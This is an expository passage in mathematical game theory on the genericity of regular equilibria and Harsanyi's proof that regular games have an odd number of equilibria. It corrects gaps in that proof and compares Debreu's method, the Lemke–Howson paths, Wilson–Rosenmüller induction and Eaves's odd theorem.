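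A 2×2 game has nine combinations of supports. If both players mix, the critical values are games in which one player's two strategies give that player equal payoffs whatever the other player does. This condition consists of two equations, so these games form sets of only six dimensions in the eight-dimensional space of games. If both players use pure strategies, there is no indifference equation, so $\rho$ copies all eight payoffs and has no critical points.

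In the remaining four combinations, one player mixes and the other does not. Suppose player 1 uses only the first row and player 2 mixes. Player 2 is then indifferent only if $b_{12} = b_{11}$, whatever $q$ is. Since the game does not depend on $q$, every point of the eight-dimensional domain is critical. The image is the seven-dimensional set of games with $b_{12} = b_{11}$, which has measure zero.

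### The same method in Debreu's economies

Harsanyi's proof has the same structure as Debreu's 1970 proof about economies, although Harsanyi cites Debreu only for the requirement that the exceptional set be closed. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, Debreu (1983) recalls that the mathematician Stephen Smale introduced him to Sard's theorem in the summer of 1968. Debreu found his proof a year later.

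*A Complement to a Paper of Debreu* (Hazewinkel, 1972) describes a setting in which consumers exchange goods, and their preferences are fixed while their initial resources vary. An economy is then a list of all consumers' resources, and an equilibrium is a list of prices at which demand equals supply. Debreu also worked backwards from the equilibrium. Given the prices, one consumer's wealth and the resources of all the others, the equality of demand and supply determines that consumer's resources. This gives a smooth map into the space of economies, and the economies with a singular equilibrium are its critical values.

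In the lecture, Debreu gives a geometric version. The pairs of an economy and one of its equilibrium price lists form a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the space of economies. The critical economies lie below the points where the surface folds, so that the tangent plane there does not project onto the whole space of economies.

All prices in Debreu's proof are positive, so one map covers every equilibrium. Probabilities in a game can be zero, so Harsanyi needs a separate map for each combination of supports and also has to deal with unused strategies.

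### Unused best replies

Sard's theorem does not cover equilibria with an unused best reply, because $\det M$ need not be zero there. For example, the equilibrium of the one-cell game in which both players choose B is irregular, but it has no indifference equations, so $\rho$ has no critical points.

Harsanyi's proof passes over this case because of an error about determinants. He equates the determinant of the map's derivative with that of the full equilibrium equations, and claims that deleting the rows and columns of the unused strategies leaves the latter unchanged. In fact, each deletion removes a factor. In von Stengel's example with three rows and two columns, Harsanyi's determinant is −12/25 if the middle row is the reference strategy. Deleting the unused top row changes it to 4/5. The factor that drops out is −3/5, the probability of the reference row times the top row's payoff gap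 of −1. (Replacing his equations by the solved ones, as he does to define the map, introduces further factors, but these are never zero.)

If all the payoff gaps are nonzero, the deletions do not affect whether the determinant is zero, and the argument works. If a gap is zero, the full determinant is zero but the reduced one may not be, as in the one-cell game, where the full determinant is 0 and the reduced one is 1. Proving that almost all games are regular therefore also requires proving that almost all games are quasi-strict, meaning that none of their equilibria has an unused best reply. Harsanyi proves this in a theorem just before but does not use it in this proof.

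His proof of that theorem also has a gap. He considers the set of games that have an equilibrium with a given support. If the equilibrium is quasi-strict, every unused strategy earns strictly less than the strategies in use, and he concludes that the game is in the interior of the set. If an unused strategy earns the same as those in use, he concludes that the game is on the boundary, which consists of finitely many pieces of lower dimension.

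The second conclusion can fail if a game has two equilibria with the same support. Vujić notes that a generic game with three players and two strategies each can have up to two completely mixed equilibria. The Solan game has two if we lower every player's payoff from a by 0.04. In one, all players choose a with probability 0.4, and in the other with probability 0.6. Both are regular and give every player a payoff of 0.

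Suppose player 1 also has a third option, c, which pays −0.6 if player 2 chooses a and 0.4 if player 2 chooses b. (The other two players' payoffs when player 1 chooses c can be anything.) If player 2 chooses a with probability $x$, player 1 expects $0.4 - x$ from c. In the equilibrium at 0.4, this is 0, the same as from a and b, so c is an unused best reply and the equilibrium is not quasi-strict. In the equilibrium at 0.6, it is −0.2, so that equilibrium is still regular. Every nearby game therefore has an equilibrium close to the one at 0.6 with the same support, so the game is in the interior of Harsanyi's set despite the equilibrium at 0.4.

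We can repair the proof by solving for one more payoff. If an unused strategy $k$ of player $i$ is a best reply, the equilibrium also satisfies $D_i(k) = 0$. As before, only this equation contains player $i$'s payoff from $k$ when all the others use their reference strategies. That payoff has the positive coefficient $c_i$, so we can solve for it. This leaves $d$ probabilities and $nK - d - 1$ payoffs to choose, a total of $nK - 1$ numbers, which is one fewer than the dimension of the space of games.

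The image of a smooth map from a lower-dimensional space has measure zero. If we cut a cube in the domain into about $1/\varepsilon^{nK-1}$ small cubes of side $\varepsilon$, the image of each has volume at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon^{nK}$, so the total volume is at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$. Since there are finitely many choices of the supports, the player $i$ and the strategy $k$, almost every game has no unused best replies, apart from the question of closedness. In the one-cell game, the additional equation for player 1 is $a_{12} = a_{22}$, which defines one of the seven-dimensional slices from the count of 2×2 equilibria.

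Swenson and colleagues divide their proof for potential games in the same way, using Sard's theorem for singular indifference equations and a dimension count for unused best replies. Vujić covers both cases with one application of Sard's theorem. He treats each equation that sets a probability to zero, or makes two strategies tie, as a surface in the space of profiles. For almost all games, these surfaces intersect transversally, so each independent equation lowers the dimension of the intersection by one. The space of profiles has dimension $m$, and an equilibrium satisfies $m$ independent equations, one for each unused strategy and one for each used strategy other than the reference strategies. An unused best reply would add another equation, but $m + 1$ such surfaces have no common point in $m$ dimensions.

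### Why the irregular games form a closed set

As we have seen, every game close enough to a regular one is regular, so the irregular games form a closed set. Harsanyi proves this by taking a convergent sequence of irregular games and one irregular equilibrium from each. Some subsequence of these equilibria has constant supports and converges to a profile $p^0$, which is an equilibrium of the limit game. Harsanyi argues that the determinant is continuous and is zero at every equilibrium in the sequence, so it must also be zero at $p^0$.

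This leaves out the case where the probability of a player's reference strategy goes to zero along the sequence. If that player has three or more strategies, Harsanyi's determinant at $p^0$ would then be zero whether or not the equilibrium is regular.

However, $p^0$ is always irregular if the support shrinks in the limit. Suppose a strategy has positive probability along the sequence but probability zero at $p^0$. It earns the player's expected payoff in every game of the sequence and, by continuity, in the limit too. It is therefore an unused best reply at $p^0$, so $p^0$ is not quasi-strict. This happened in the coordination example when the mixed equilibrium merged with a pure one. If the support does not shrink, the reference strategies remain in it and Harsanyi's argument is valid. We don't need to separate the two cases if we use the equations that compare each strategy with the player's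 expected payoff, because their determinant is continuous and involves no reference strategy.

The irregular games of a given size therefore form a closed set of measure zero. Regular equilibria are quasi-strict, so this set includes every game with an equilibrium in which some player has an unused best reply.

### What closedness adds

Because the set of irregular games is closed, every regular game has a neighbourhood of regular games. Debreu points out that this matters in practice because, together with the continuity of the equilibria, it makes the model's explanation robust to "unavoidable errors in the measurement of the parameters".

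*Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* proves that the regular bimatrix games form an open and dense set. To conclude that almost all bimatrix games are regular, we must also show that the other games have measure zero, because an open and dense set can be small. For example, suppose we list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 and put an open interval of length $0.1/2^n$ around the $n$-th one. The union of these intervals is open, and it is dense between 0 and 1, but its total length is at most 0.1, so a number drawn uniformly at random from that range lies outside it with probability at least 0.9.

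The set of irregular games cannot have such a complicated structure. A game is irregular if some profile satisfies certain polynomial equations and inequalities. The games with such a profile form a semialgebraic set, meaning a set described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in the payoffs. A semialgebraic set has measure zero exactly when its dimension is lower than that of the surrounding space, or equivalently when it contains no box. Taking its closure does not raise its dimension. For regular games, "open and dense" and "almost all" are therefore equivalent. Vujić uses this property to conclude that the exceptional set in his theorem has lower dimension.

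### Regular games close to irregular ones

The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood around a regular game. For 2×2 games with all eight payoffs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, we can work out how often it is small by calculating the probability that changing one payoff by less than $\delta$ can make the game irregular.

As before, the gains from choosing A instead of B are $g_A$ and $g_B$ for player 1 and $h_A$ and $h_B$ for player 2, where the subscript gives the opponent's choice. A 2×2 game can be irregular only if one of these four gains is zero. The tie $g_A = 0$ makes the game irregular unless player 2 prefers B whatever player 1 does, in which case player 2 never plays A in equilibrium. Similarly, the tie $g_B = 0$ makes it irregular unless player 2 always prefers A. So if $h_A$ and $h_B$ have opposite signs, either of these ties makes the game irregular,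 and if they have the same sign, only one does. Each case has probability 1/2.

A single gain is at least $\delta$ in absolute value with probability $s = (1-\delta)^2$. The probability that none of player 1's relevant gains is closer to zero than $\delta$ is therefore the average of $s^2$ and $s$. The same holds independently for player 2, so the probability that no such change makes the game irregular is

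$$\left(\frac{s + s^2}{2}\right)^2.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 0.942, so 5.8% of the games can become irregular when one payoff changes by less than 0.01. For $\delta = 0.1$, 46% can become irregular when one payoff changes by less than 0.1. Games near an irregular one are therefore common, even though irregular games have probability zero.

The theorem also does not imply that almost all games in a class with built-in relations among the payoffs are regular, because the whole class can have measure zero.

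### Two players and the nondegeneracy condition

For two-player games, the result has an elementary proof that does not use Sard's theorem. A two-player game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than pure strategies in its support. Every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game is regular, so it is enough to show that almost all two-player games are nondegenerate.

Suppose player 2 has a mixed strategy with $k$ columns in its support and at least $k + 1$ best replies. Take $k + 1$ of these rows, let $A'$ be the table of player 1's payoffs in these rows and columns, and let $y$ be the list of the columns' probabilities. All the rows earn the same payoff $v$, so $A'y = v\mathbf{1}$, or equivalently

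$$\begin{pmatrix} A' & -\mathbf{1} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} y \\ v \end{pmatrix} = 0.$$

The matrix on the left is square, with $k + 1$ rows and columns. It sends a nonzero vector to zero, so its determinant is zero. For $k = 1$, this means that two payoffs in the same column are equal. The determinant is a polynomial in the payoffs that is not zero everywhere, and the zeros of such a polynomial form a closed set of measure zero. There are finitely many choices of rows and columns, and the same argument applies to player 2's payoffs, so the degenerate games are contained in a closed set of measure zero. The set of degenerate games is also closed, because in the limit a support can only shrink and ties persist.

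With three or more players, the conditions for a tie are no longer linear, so a single determinant cannot test them.

### How hard it is to check a particular game

Almost all games are nondegenerate, but checking whether a particular game is can be hard. *On the Complexity of Deciding Degeneracy in Games* (Du, 2009) proves that deciding whether a bimatrix game is degenerate is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is nondegenerate is co-NP-complete. A mixed strategy with too many best replies proves that a game is degenerate, and this proof is quick to check. Establishing nondegeneracy requires ruling out every such strategy. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide either question for all bimatrix games.

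Du's proof translates a logical formula into a game. The formula has $n$ clauses, each with three terms, and a clause is satisfied if at least one of its terms is true. There are seven ways to satisfy a clause, so player 2 gets $7n$ columns, one for each clause and each way of satisfying it. Player 1 has three kinds of rows:

- For each column, a matching row pays 1 against that column and 0 against the others.
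- One special row always pays $1/n$.
- For each pair of columns that assign contradictory values to some variable, a penalty row pays slightly more than 1/2 against both columns and 0 against the others.

If some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, player 2 can play the $n$ columns that agree with it, each with probability $1/n$. The $n$ matching rows and the special row then earn $1/n$ each. No penalty row earns as much, because these columns do not contradict each other. Player 1 has $n + 1$ best replies to a strategy with $n$ columns, so the game is degenerate. If player 2 gave two contradictory columns probability $1/n$ each, their penalty row would earn more than $1/n$, and the rows earning $1/n$ would no longer be best replies. Du shows that, with carefully chosen payoffs in the penalty rows, the game is degenerate only if the formula can be satisfied.

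If every payoff is 0 or 1 and each player has at least two strategies, a game is nondegenerate when there is *exactly* one 1 in each column of player 1's table and in each row of player 2's, and only then. Every best reply then earns a positive payoff, and at most $k$ rows can earn one against a mix of $k$ columns. Du's paper gives the condition as at most one 1 in each of these columns and rows. The one-cell game meets that condition but is degenerate, because both of player 1's strategies earn 0 if player 2 chooses B.

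These results are about nondegeneracy, which is stronger than regularity, so they do not settle how hard it is to check whether a game is regular. One can list the candidates for equilibria, but the list quickly becomes long. If both players have six strategies, there are 923 pairs of supports of equal size, and if both have 20, there are about 138 billion. Vujić used a computer to examine 923 candidate points for a six-by-six game of von Stengel's that has 75 equilibria. The game fails some of Vujić's conditions for being generic, but the points are all regular, so a small change in the payoffs produces a generic game that also has 75 equilibria.

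Adding small random amounts to the payoffs avoids the check, because it makes a bimatrix game nondegenerate with probability one. Du notes that the effect on the speed of the Lemke–Howson algorithm is unclear. Changing the payoffs this way can also remove equilibria, such as the irregular one in the one-cell game.

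## Why the number of equilibria is odd

A regular game has finitely many equilibria, and their number stays the same when the payoffs change slightly. To prove that the number is also odd, Harsanyi placed the game in a family of altered games, one of which obviously has a single equilibrium. As we move through the family, the equilibria trace out paths. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. One end is the single equilibrium of the altered game, and the others are the equilibria of the original game, so the original game has an odd number of equilibria.

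### Logarithmic games

For each number $t$ between 0 and 1, Harsanyi gives player $i$ the payoff

$$(1-t)\,U_i(p) + t \sum_{k} \log p_i(k).$$

At $t = 0$ this is the original game. For $t > 0$ he calls the game logarithmic. Each player in a logarithmic game chooses probabilities directly, and the payoff depends on that choice. At $t = 1$ only the logarithms remain, and each player's payoff depends only on the player's own probabilities.

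The logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. For any $t > 0$, a player who gives some pure strategy probability zero therefore gets a payoff of minus infinity. So in every equilibrium of a logarithmic game, all players give positive probability to all their pure strategies.

The first term of the payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities and the second is strictly concave, so each player has exactly one best reply. At this reply, shifting a little probability from one strategy to another brings no gain, which means that

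$$(1-t)\,U_i(k, p_{-i}) + \frac{t}{p_i(k)}$$

has the same value for all of player $i$'s strategies $k$. If we multiply by $p_i(k)$ and add over $k$, we find that this value is $(1-t)U_i(p) + tK_i$, where $K_i$ is the number of player $i$'s strategies. The equilibria of the logarithmic game are thus the profiles that satisfy

$$(1-t)\,p_i(k)\,\big[U_i(k, p_{-i}) - U_i(p)\big] + t\,\big[1 - K_i\,p_i(k)\big] = 0$$

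for every player $i$ and strategy $k$. These are polynomial equations in the probabilities and $t$. At $t = 0$ they become the equilibrium equations that we used to define regularity. As before, one equation and one probability per player are redundant, which leaves $m$ equations in $m$ free probabilities and $t$. (Harsanyi compares each strategy with a reference strategy instead. The form above is van Damme's, apart from a factor of $1-t$.)

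At $t = 0$ the equations also have solutions that are not equilibria, such as the profiles where one player chooses A and the other B in the coordination example. We need to know that a path coming from positive $t$ cannot end at one of these. Solving the equation for the payoff gap gives

$$U_i(k, p_{-i}) - U_i(p) = \frac{t}{1-t}\left(K_i - \frac{1}{p_i(k)}\right) \le \frac{t}{1-t}\,(K_i - 1).$$

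Player $i$ can therefore gain at most $(K_i - 1)\,t/(1-t)$ in the *original* game by deviating from an equilibrium of the logarithmic game. This bound goes to zero as $t$ does, so any limit of such equilibria as $t \to 0$ is an equilibrium of the original game.

### Where a path can end

Each solution with $t$ between 0 and 1 is a point $(t, p)$, and we assume for now that these points form smooth curves. We can picture the curves inside a cylinder whose cross-section is the space of strategy profiles and whose length is the range of $t$. A curve can end only on the surface of the cylinder, so we need to check the two ends, $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, and the side.

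On the side of the cylinder, some probability $p_i(k)$ is zero. The left-hand side of its equation then equals $t$, which is positive, so the equation fails. Therefore, no path can leave through the side.

At $t = 1$, the equations reduce to $1 - K_i\,p_i(k) = 0$. The only solution is for each player $i$ to play every strategy with probability $1/K_i$. The matrix of derivatives with respect to the free probabilities is diagonal with entries $-K_i$, so it is non-singular. By the implicit function theorem, exactly one path starts at this solution.

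*The end at $t = 0$.* Let $p^*$ be a regular equilibrium of the original game. The matrix of derivatives with respect to the probabilities is now the Jacobian $J$, which is non-singular. The implicit function theorem again gives exactly one solution $p(t)$ near $p^*$ for each $t$ close to zero. But the theorem allows negative probabilities, so this solution might lie outside the cylinder when $t$ is positive. The strategies that $p^*$ uses keep positive probabilities. For an unused strategy $k$, we differentiate its equation with respect to $t$ and set $t = p_i(k) = 0$:

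$$\frac{dp_i(k)}{dt}\,\big[U_i(k, p_{-i}) - U_i(p)\big] + 1 = 0.$$

A regular equilibrium is quasi-strict, so the payoff gap in the brackets is negative and the derivative is positive. The derivative equals 1 divided by the loss from switching to $k$, so for small $t$ the solution gives each unused strategy a probability of about $t$ divided by the loss from switching to it. Exactly one path enters the cylinder from $p^*$.

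Harsanyi assumes separately that the game is regular and that it is quasi-strict, but regularity implies quasi-strictness if the reference strategies are in the supports.

The one-cell game shows what quasi-strictness contributes. Both players get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. If both choose A with probability $p$, the equation is

$$(1-t)\,p^2(1-p) + t\,(1-2p) = 0.$$

For $p$ between 0 and 1/2 and positive $t$, the left-hand side is positive, so no path leads to the equilibrium where both choose B. This equilibrium is irregular because A is an unused best reply. The path from $t = 1$ leads to the other of the game's two equilibria, where both choose A.

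### Counting the ends

A smooth curve in a closed and bounded region consists of finitely many pieces, each of which is either a closed loop, which has no ends, or an arc, which has two. If a regular game has $N$ equilibria, the arcs have $N$ ends at $t = 0$ and one end at $t = 1$. The total number of ends, $N + 1$, is therefore even, so $N$ is odd.

The arc from $t = 1$ cannot return there, because only one path starts at that end, so it must end at an equilibrium of the original game, which Harsanyi calls the distinguished equilibrium. Every other arc joins two equilibria of the original game, so the remaining equilibria come in pairs.

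As Harsanyi notes, the proof also shows that an equilibrium exists, since the arc from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$ passes through every value of $t$ in between. A theorem Felix Browder proved in 1960 gives a weaker result without assuming regularity. If a continuous map of a closed, bounded and convex set into itself depends continuously on a parameter between 0 and 1, then some connected set of fixed points reaches from one end of the parameter range to the other. Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, use this theorem to explain why homotopy methods work so generally. Andreu Mas-Colell extended the theorem to allow for several best replies, as at $t = 0$, so every finite game has a connected set of solutions leading from the purely logarithmic game to some equilibrium. But this set may branch or widen, and then we cannot count its ends.

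### The paths in the coordination example

Both players get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If they choose A with probabilities $x$ and $y$, player 1's equation is

$$(1-t)\,x(1-x)(3y-1) + t\,(1-2x) = 0,$$

and player 2's is the same with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. For $t$ between 0 and 1, we can rewrite player 1's equation as

$$y = \frac13 + \frac{t}{3(1-t)}\left(\frac{1}{1-x} - \frac1x\right).$$

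The right-hand side increases with $x$, and player 2's equation gives $x$ as the same increasing function of $y$. As in the Solan game, it follows that all solutions are symmetric. Writing $p$ for the common probability gives

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{(3p-1)\,p(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

The left-hand side is positive, which rules out values of $p$ from 1/3 to 1/2. The remaining solutions form two separate paths.

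For $p$ above 1/2, the right-hand side equals $p(1-p)$ times $\frac32 + \frac{1}{2(2p-1)}$. Both factors fall as $p$ rises from 1/2 to 1, so $t$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 along this path, which leads from equal mixing to the distinguished equilibrium, where both players choose A.

The right-hand side is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1/3$ and positive in between. Along the path that starts at the equilibrium where both players choose B, $t$ rises to about 0.0965 at $p \approx 0.194$, then falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1/3. The path therefore joins that equilibrium to the mixed one.

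| $t$ | Probability of A in each equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.594 |
| 0.1 | 0.943 |
| 0.05 | 0.060, 0.300, 0.973 |
| 0 | 0, 1/3, 1 |

At $t = 0.05$, a player can gain at most $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.053, by switching strategies in the original game. In the equilibrium at 0.973, a player would gain about 0.051 by switching to playing A with certainty, so the bound is nearly tight.

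At the turning point, two equilibria of the logarithmic game merge, and for larger $t$ neither exists. The matrix of derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ is singular there, but the curve is still smooth, and its tangent points in a direction in which $t$ does not change. The solutions near a point form one smooth arc as long as the $m$ equations have independent derivatives when $t$ is counted among the variables.

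### Do the solutions always form a curve?

Regularity is a condition on the original game, so it controls the solutions only near $t = 0$. Near $t = 1$, the solutions are well behaved in every game. In between, regularity does not prevent the solution set from crossing itself or containing a surface.

Crossings do occur, even in very simple regular games. Suppose both players get 1 if they choose the same action, whether A or B, and 0 otherwise. The solutions are again symmetric, and the equation factors:

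$$(2p-1)\,\big[(1-t)\,p(1-p) - t\big] = 0.$$

For every $t$, $p = 1/2$ is a solution. The other solutions satisfy $p(1-p) = t/(1-t)$, which is possible only for $t \le 1/5$. They form a curve from the equilibrium at A to the one at B, and this curve crosses the line $p = 1/2$ at $t = 1/5$. Four arcs meet at the crossing, and it is not clear which of them belong together.

Harsanyi handles this case with a theorem of Puiseux, by which each branch of an algebraic curve can be described by power series, even at a singular point. Each arc that runs into the point therefore continues analytically into exactly one arc on the other side. Here the line continues straight, so the mixed equilibrium is the distinguished one, the two pure equilibria form a pair, and the total is still odd.

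Surfaces in the solution set are a more serious problem, because a path that reaches one has no unique continuation. Harsanyi writes that the solution set is "typically" a curve but may contain surfaces of various dimensions in degenerate cases. His theorem covers every regular game, but the proof doesn't return to the degenerate cases.

We can close this gap by changing the payoffs slightly. For $t$ strictly between 0 and 1, we write the equations with a reference strategy $r_i$ for each player:

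$$(1-t)\,D_i(k) + t\left(\frac{1}{p_i(k)} - \frac{1}{p_i(r_i)}\right) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \neq r_i,$$

where $D_i(k)$ is the advantage of $k$ over $r_i$. As in the proof that almost all games are regular, we can solve each equation for one payoff, the one that player $i$ gets from $k$ when all the others use their reference strategies.

Now we treat the payoffs as variables too. The combinations of $t$, $p$ and a game that satisfy the equations form a smooth surface. A point on it is determined by $t$, the $m$ free probabilities and all but $m$ of the $nK$ payoffs, so the surface has $nK + 1$ dimensions. The space of games has $nK$ dimensions, so projecting the surface onto it lowers the dimension by one. Sard's theorem also holds for such maps, and it implies that for almost every game, the points of the surface that project to that game form a smooth curve.

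Let $\Gamma$ be any regular game, and let $N$ be the number of its equilibria. As we have seen, every game close enough to $\Gamma$ is regular and also has $N$ equilibria. We can choose one of these games whose solutions form a smooth curve. Counting the ends of that curve shows that $N$ is odd, whatever the solution set of $\Gamma$ itself looks like for $t$ between 0 and 1.

Perturbing the payoffs keeps the number of equilibria odd, but how the equilibria pair up depends on the perturbation. If we raise the payoff from coordinating on A to 1.01 in the game with the crossing, the four arcs separate into two paths. One leads from $t = 1$ to the equilibrium at A, and the other joins B to the mixed equilibrium. If we raise the payoff from coordinating on B instead, the path from $t = 1$ leads to B, and the other joins A to the mixed equilibrium. Both perturbed games have three equilibria, but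 the path from $t = 1$ reaches a different one in each, which matters to anyone who wants to use the path to select an equilibrium.

In his version of the proof, Van Damme adds only a small multiple of the logarithms, so that each equilibrium has exactly one counterpart. He then counts the counterparts by adding up signs, without using the intermediate values of $t$.

Logarithmic terms also help in computing equilibria. *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure* adds them to an existing method for stochastic games, in which play moves between states depending on the players' choices. The existing method is guaranteed to converge only for generic games, but with the logarithmic terms it is guaranteed to converge for all finite discounted stochastic games. The path to an equilibrium is also smooth and stays in the interior, which makes it faster to follow.

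### Labels and the Lemke–Howson path

Lemke and Howson gave the first pairing proof in 1964. It covers two-player games and requires no calculus. Lloyd Shapley later presented it using labels, with one label for each pure strategy of either player. A mixed strategy's labels are the player's own pure strategies that it does not use and the opponent's pure strategies that are best replies to it. By the best response condition, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy is either unused or a best reply, which means that the two players' mixed strategies together have every label.

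The proof assumes that the game is nondegenerate, so no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than pure strategies in its support. A strategy of player $i$ then has at most $K_i$ labels, and only finitely many strategies have exactly $K_i$. We call these strategies nodes and join two of them by an edge if they share all but one of their labels. For each player we also add an artificial node, 0, which uses no strategies and has all of the player's own labels. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) calls the pair (0, 0) the artificial equilibrium, because it has every label but does not represent a pair of strategies.

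In the coordination example, with a subscript for the player, the nodes carry these labels:

| Node | Labels for player 1 | Labels for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A₁, B₁ | A₂, B₂ |
| Plays A | B₁, A₂ | B₂, A₁ |
| Plays B | A₁, B₂ | A₂, B₁ |
| Plays A with probability 1/3 | A₂, B₂ | A₁, B₁ |

Each of the three equilibria has all four labels, and so does (0, 0).

We now choose one label, say A₁, and allow it to be missing. From (0, 0), player 1 gives up A₁ and keeps B₁, moving along an edge to the node "plays A". The pair now has the labels B₁ and A₂ from player 1, and A₂ and B₂ from player 2. Since A₂ occurs twice, player 2 can give it up and keep B₂, also moving to "plays A". This node has the missing label A₁, so we have found the equilibrium where both play A.

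In general, a pair of nodes has $K_1 + K_2$ labels, counting repetitions. If only the chosen label is missing, exactly one label occurs twice. Either player can give up the duplicate, so exactly two edges lead away from the pair. If no label is missing, only one player has the chosen label, so exactly one edge leads away. The pairs therefore form paths and loops, as the solutions of Harsanyi's equations do, and the ends of the paths are the equilibria and (0, 0). Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even, and excluding (0, 0) leaves an odd number of equilibria.

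Herings and Peeters compare this to fleeing through a haunted house in which no room has more than two doors. A visitor who never turns back can't enter a room twice, because that room would need a third door. The visitor must therefore eventually reach a room with only one door.

If we start from the equilibrium where both play B and again give up A₁, player 1 moves to the mixed strategy. The label A₂ then occurs twice, so player 2 gives it up and moves to the mixed strategy too. The equilibrium where both play B is therefore paired with the mixed equilibrium, as on Harsanyi's path. But if B₁ is the label that may be missing, the path from (0, 0) leads to the equilibrium where both play B, and the equilibrium where both play A is paired with the mixed one. Unlike Harsanyi's starting point, the Lemke–Howson path depends on an arbitrary choice of label.

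Wilson later interpreted this choice as a change of payoffs. As Herings and Peeters explain it, the player whose strategy is the missing label receives a bonus for using it. The bonus starts large enough to make the strategy dominant, then shrinks to zero. In the example, a bonus above 2 makes player 1 choose B whatever player 2 does, so both play B, and they continue to do so as the bonus disappears. Lemke and Howson, like Harsanyi, thus start from a game with an obvious equilibrium and follow it back to the original game.

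The Lemke–Howson path consists of straight segments, and moving from one node to the next takes one pivot step, the basic operation of linear programming. The proof is therefore also an algorithm that finds an equilibrium exactly, in finitely many steps. Van Damme points out that the algorithm guarantees only one equilibrium. In the example, we can find the other two by restarting with different labels. Restarting with label B₁ from the equilibrium where both players play A leads to the mixed equilibrium, and restarting from there with label A₁ leads to the equilibrium where both play B. In other games, restarting may not reach every equilibrium.

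The path can also be very long. Ickstadt and colleagues cite games constructed by Savani and von Stengel in which the algorithm's number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the game. Ickstadt and colleagues add that these games require extremely precise payoffs, so they are unlikely to arise in practice.

Meister (1984), in *A generalization of an oddness-theorem for bimatrix games*, weakened the assumption of nondegeneracy. He proved that if a two-player game has finitely many equilibria, an odd number of them are nondegenerate. The one-cell game has two equilibria, so exactly one is nondegenerate. The theorem also implies that if a two-player game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is nondegenerate.

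### Wilson and Rosenmüller: adding one player at a time

Wilson and Rosenmüller extended the pairing to three or more players by induction on the number of players. Vujić goes through the argument in detail.

Suppose some player $i$ must play a particular pure strategy $k$. The others then play a game with one fewer player, which by induction has an odd number of equilibria. (A generic one-player game has a single best strategy, and so one equilibrium.) Now let player $i$ play any strategy, and consider the profiles that satisfy all the equilibrium conditions, except that player $i$ may use $k$ even if it earns less than the other strategies player $i$ uses. Dropping this one condition leaves one degree of freedom, so in a sufficiently generic game these profiles form curves.

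A curve ends in one of three ways:

- The strategy $k$ becomes as good as the others in use. The profile is then an equilibrium of the full game.
- The probability of $k$ falls to zero. This too is an equilibrium of the full game.
- The probability of $k$ rises to 1. The profile is then an equilibrium of the smaller game but not of the full game, because player $i$ would rather switch.

Let $a$ be the number of profiles that are equilibria of both games, $b$ the number that are equilibria of the smaller game only, and $c$ the number that are equilibria of the full game only. The curves have $b + c$ ends, so $b + c$ is even. By induction, $a + b$ is odd. The full game has $a + c = (a + b) + (b + c) - 2b$ equilibria, which is therefore an odd number.

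In matching pennies, suppose player 1 wants the coins to match and is committed to heads. Player 2 then chooses tails, and this profile is the only equilibrium of the smaller game. It isn't an equilibrium of the full game, so $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. After we release player 1, the curve starts at this profile. Player 1's probability of heads falls from 1 to 1/2 while player 2 keeps choosing tails. At 1/2, player 2 becomes indifferent, and player 2's probability of heads can rise from 0. When it reaches 1/2, player 1 also becomes indifferent, and the curve ends at the mixed equilibrium. So $c = 1$, and the full game has one equilibrium.

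This assumption is stronger than Harsanyi's regularity, which concerns only the equilibria, because the argument needs well-behaved curves throughout the space of profiles. Almost all games have such curves, by Vujić's transversality theorem.

The induction suggests a way to compute an equilibrium, by finding one with a single free player, then with two, and so on until all players are free. Herings and Peeters note that it is not directly suitable for computation, because the paths are curved and a computer can't follow them exactly. A program can instead solve a piecewise linear approximation of the equations exactly, or follow the true path approximately in small numerical steps. Harsanyi's path has the same limitation, even with two players.

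### Eaves's odd theorem

The pairing argument also works outside game theory. Let $f$ be a continuous, piecewise linear map from a bounded convex polyhedron to itself, meaning that the polyhedron can be cut into finitely many pieces on each of which $f$ is linear up to adding a constant. *An Odd Theorem* (Eaves, 1970) proves that if every fixed point of $f$ lies in the interior of such a piece, the number of fixed points is odd.

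In one dimension, the graph of $f$ is a broken line over the interval from 0 to 1. It starts above the diagonal and ends below it, because the condition excludes fixed points at 0 and 1. Fixed points are where the graph meets the diagonal, and inside a linear piece it can meet the diagonal only by crossing it. The graph must cross an odd number of times to get from one side to the other. The theorem excludes fixed points at kinks because the graph could touch the diagonal there without crossing it, which could make the number of fixed points even.

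In higher dimensions, Eaves cuts the polyhedron into simplices (triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in space) and places it inside one larger simplex. He extends $f$ to the larger simplex by sending all the outer corners to one suitably chosen point of the polyhedron. The points that $f$ moves in one fixed direction form broken lines, which he then follows. One of these lines starts on an outer face of the large simplex, and the only other ends are the fixed points, where the distance moved shrinks to zero. Inside a linear piece with a single fixed point, exactly one of these lines leads away from that point. The condition on the pieces therefore plays the same role as regularity in Harsanyi's proof, and the distance moved takes the place of $t$.

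The proof also yields an algorithm, which crosses one simplex with each pivot step. Any continuous map has piecewise linear approximations, so the algorithm can find a point that the map moves by as little as we like. Eaves uses this to deduce Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, on which Nash based his 1951 existence proof. But this does not determine how many equilibria a game has, because the map in Nash's proof is not piecewise linear, and an approximation to it may have more fixed points than the game has equilibria. To match them one to one, we would again need a condition on how the map behaves near each equilibrium.

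Eaves mentions that Edwin Spanier showed him a different proof of the theorem that gives slightly stronger results. It assigns each fixed point an integer, called its degree, and adds the degrees instead of pairing the fixed points.

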